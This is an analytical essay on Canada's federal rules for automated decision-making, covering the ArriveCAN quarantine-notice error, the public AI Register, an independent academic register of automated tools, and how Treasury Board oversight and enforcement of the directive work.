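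- An identifiable person takes a positive action, such as selecting an option or signing a form, to show what they have decided.
- The department records the information that person relied on.
- Only that action can trigger the consequences, so the software cannot cause harm by default.

These conditions are more precise than the directive's rule on human decisions. At Level III, that rule already requires a human to make the final decision, so an automatic instruction to quarantine would conflict with it. But the rule does not include a way to prevent such instructions, whereas a tester could check these conditions by seeing whether any message goes out before an officer has acted. The record of what the officer relied on would also help in disputes like the one over Chinook, though it would not prove that the officer had thought carefully, since someone can select an option in two seconds.

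The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version and more than 2,700 tests of existing functions. It argued that no developer can find every error before a release, and that changing pandemic rules had forced it to produce 177 releases in two and a half years. The Commissioner's office accepted that perfection was impossible. But since at least April 2022, the agency's help page had offered a form for vaccinated travellers who received quarantine notices by mistake. The agency had therefore known about this kind of error for two months and could have tested for it.

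The agency found the defect on 14 July and fixed it by 20 July. It at first refused to correct the false records it still held. On 30 May 2023, the day the Commissioner's special report reached Parliament, it told the Commissioner's office that it had corrected them. The timing suggests that publicity influenced the agency more than the recommendation did.

### What the AI Register contains

An AIA covers one system, so the public also needs a list of the systems that departments use. CFJC Today's *Ottawa drafting public registry of AI projects as tech spreads through government* reported that the government's AI strategy promised a public registry and that officials were working on it. The government released the first AI Register in November 2025 and hoped it would also help departments avoid duplicating each other's work.

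Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analyzed all 409 systems in the register, which came from 42 institutions:

| Characteristic | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Designed for federal employees | 86.3% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Built in-house | 43.3% |
| Built by outside vendors | 38.1% |
| Use personal information | 21.4% |
| Data practices not specified | 24.4% |

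The researchers also coded what departments wrote about algorithms, administrative processes and human discretion. Departments often described technical capabilities and expected time savings, but rarely explained how employees learn to interpret a system's output, combine it with their own judgment or recognize when the system fails.

SSAName3, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, uses 28 personal information banks, the most of any system in the AI Register, but its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags. A traveller could not tell from the register whether an officer would treat a flag as one clue among several or as an order to search someone. The entry for Security Screening Automation, another of the agency's tools, is clearer because it includes a statement that humans make the final decisions.

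Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI systems as reliable tools and leaves out the decisions that people might want to contest. They warn that this could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". Their evidence supports the first point better than the warning, because they studied the register's text and did not observe anyone using the systems. A department that wrote nothing about training may still train its staff well. One researcher did the initial coding and discussed it with the other three, but they did not measure how consistently different people would code the same entries. Still, a public register should let people learn how officers use a system without filing an access-to-information request.

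The researchers also found no register entry under the name Chinook, possibly because IRCC says the tool does not use AI. If so, software that affects thousands of applications can stay off the register because the department does not consider it AI.

### Redden's independent register

Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University, had already compiled her own list, the Tracking Automated Governance register. She assembled it over two years, with some help, from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. By April 2024 it contained 303 automated tools, 95% of them used by federal agencies.

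Her list includes software the Canada Revenue Agency used to predict how a court would rule on a tax case, and AI the Office of the Superintendent of Bankruptcy used to flag debtors who might not be complying with the rules. It also includes two platforms the Department of National Defence used in hiring, one to shortlist candidates and the other to assess their personality and cognitive ability. That program ended in March 2021, before the directive applied to hiring.

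Redden often could not find out when or why a department had introduced a tool, what data the tool used or whether it was still running. Her list is therefore a better guide to the variety of federal automation than to the number of tools in use at once. Her difficulty also shows how hard it was for outsiders to get basic facts before the government published its own register.

### Why the two lists do not give a compliance rate

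Dividing the number of AIAs by the number of systems does not give a compliance rate, because many of the systems do not need an AIA. Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of the 303 tools in Redden's register (about 12) had a publicly available government assessment. For the AI Register, dividing 23 AIAs by 409 systems gives less than 6%.

When The Canadian Press, a news agency, asked why there were so few assessments, a TBS spokesperson said that many federal uses of AI have no direct impact on individuals or businesses. Redden's register includes software that looks for marine mammals in aerial images and a voice assistant that the navy tried out on ships. According to the Government of Canada, AI that departments don't use in administrative decisions still has to meet other rules, such as those on privacy and security.

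The AI Register includes other systems that may not need a published AIA. About 180 of them are still in development, and departments only have to publish an AIA before launch. Some might be older than the directive's April 2020 cut-off. The register also includes a Canada Revenue Agency system that looks for fraudulent transactions, and the directive doesn't cover that agency.

The directive may also apply to some of the 86% of systems designed for employees. Employees include officers who decide on benefits, and a system that helps them can determine whether someone gets paid. One entry describes a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers, and the directive can cover that kind of summary.

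Algorithmic impact assessments also do not correspond one-to-one with AI systems. Three of the seven systems in IRCC's reply to Parliament have assessments but do not use AI, so they may not belong in an AI register. The employment insurance model has two assessments, while other assessments each cover several tools.

These differences can greatly change the compliance rate. About 160 of the registered systems are in production. If the directive covered only 30 of them and 23 had an AIA, the rate would be 77%. If it covered 100 and 10 had one, the rate would be 10%. The public could calculate the actual rate if TBS had departments state in each register entry whether the directive applies and, if it does, link to the AIA.

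### The check that TBS carried out

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) examined compliance across government in its *Management Accountability Framework 2022-23 government-wide report* (2023), an assessment of how well departments are managed. For the first time, the assessment included two questions about automated decisions, covering systems that departments had launched since April 2020 for services to people outside government.

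The organizations that identified at least one automation project had completed and published an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). But only 50% of them, against a target of 100%, showed that they followed the applicable transparency rules. These rules include notifying clients, explaining decisions to them, documenting decisions and releasing government-owned source code.

The report does not say how many organizations the 50% figure covers. It says most organizations were not assessed on these questions because they used no automated systems in administrative decisions. There were so few AIAs at the time that 50% could mean three organizations out of six. IRCC told Parliament it had received a perfect score, so the failures must have been at other organizations.

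A more serious weakness is that departments identified their own projects. If a department wrongly believed its software was outside the directive, it would have reported nothing, and TBS would probably have left it out of the results instead of counting it as a failure. The 100% result for AIAs therefore means that departments which recognized a covered system published an assessment, but it does not measure how many covered systems departments missed.

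The two questions also did not cover the human decision rule. TBS did not ask whether departments had put their systems at the right level, how long officers spent on each case or how often they overrode the software. IRCC could therefore get a perfect score without showing that its officers would notice a mistake.

This exercise was a management assessment, and the ArriveCAN case was an investigation of one complaint under the Privacy Act, so neither was a government-wide audit of the directive. An auditor would have to start with the software departments use, including tools they had decided the directive did not cover, and then recalculate the scores from the supporting documents. The Auditor General would be well placed to do this because the office reports to Parliament and did not write the directive. Departments' internal auditors could check their own systems sooner, but they answer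 to the deputy heads whose compliance they would be checking.

### Weak enforcement or patient support?

Participants in the third review told the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) that there was too little public information on whether departments met the requirements. Redden argues more broadly that the government should keep better track of its own AI and allow more public debate about which systems it should use. Western News (2024) reports that the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as drafted at the time, would not have applied to the government's own use of AI. The bill stalled, but even if it had passed, oversight of the government's AI would have remained mostly with TBS.

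TBS relies on early advice. In its 2023 management report, it encouraged departments to contact the Office of the Chief Information Officer and start the AIA while they were still designing a system. This can prevent problems, since a team that learns during design that its software is at Level III can plan for enough officers. A penalty after launch would come too late to help people the software has already refused. Strict penalties might also discourage departments from admitting that a system is covered.

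Half of the organizations with automation projects failed to show that they met the transparency rules. TBS responded in the report by encouraging departments to understand the policy and adopt the measures. It did not name the organizations or set a deadline for them to correct the problem. This is about the mildest response on the Treasury Board's own enforcement scale.

TBS had not disciplined anyone under the directive by the time of the third review. IRCC told Parliament in 2023 that nobody had found the department or any of its employees in breach. The Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that hears refugee claims, said in the same reply that it had done no AIAs and bought no AI or automated decision services. These answers may be accurate, but a department can also have no recorded breaches because nobody has examined its systems closely.

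Some federal projects have ended, though not necessarily because of the directive. The Public Health Agency dropped a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide, citing cost and methodology among its reasons. A case would count as enforcement only if TBS or a deputy head stopped a system or restricted its use because the department had broken the directive.

TBS now has better tools for finding such cases. Since the 2025 revision, departments have a new reporting duty and probably must also record overrides, and the AI Register gives TBS a list of systems to ask about. TBS could start with the roughly 160 systems in production and have each department explain in writing why any system without an AIA does not need one.
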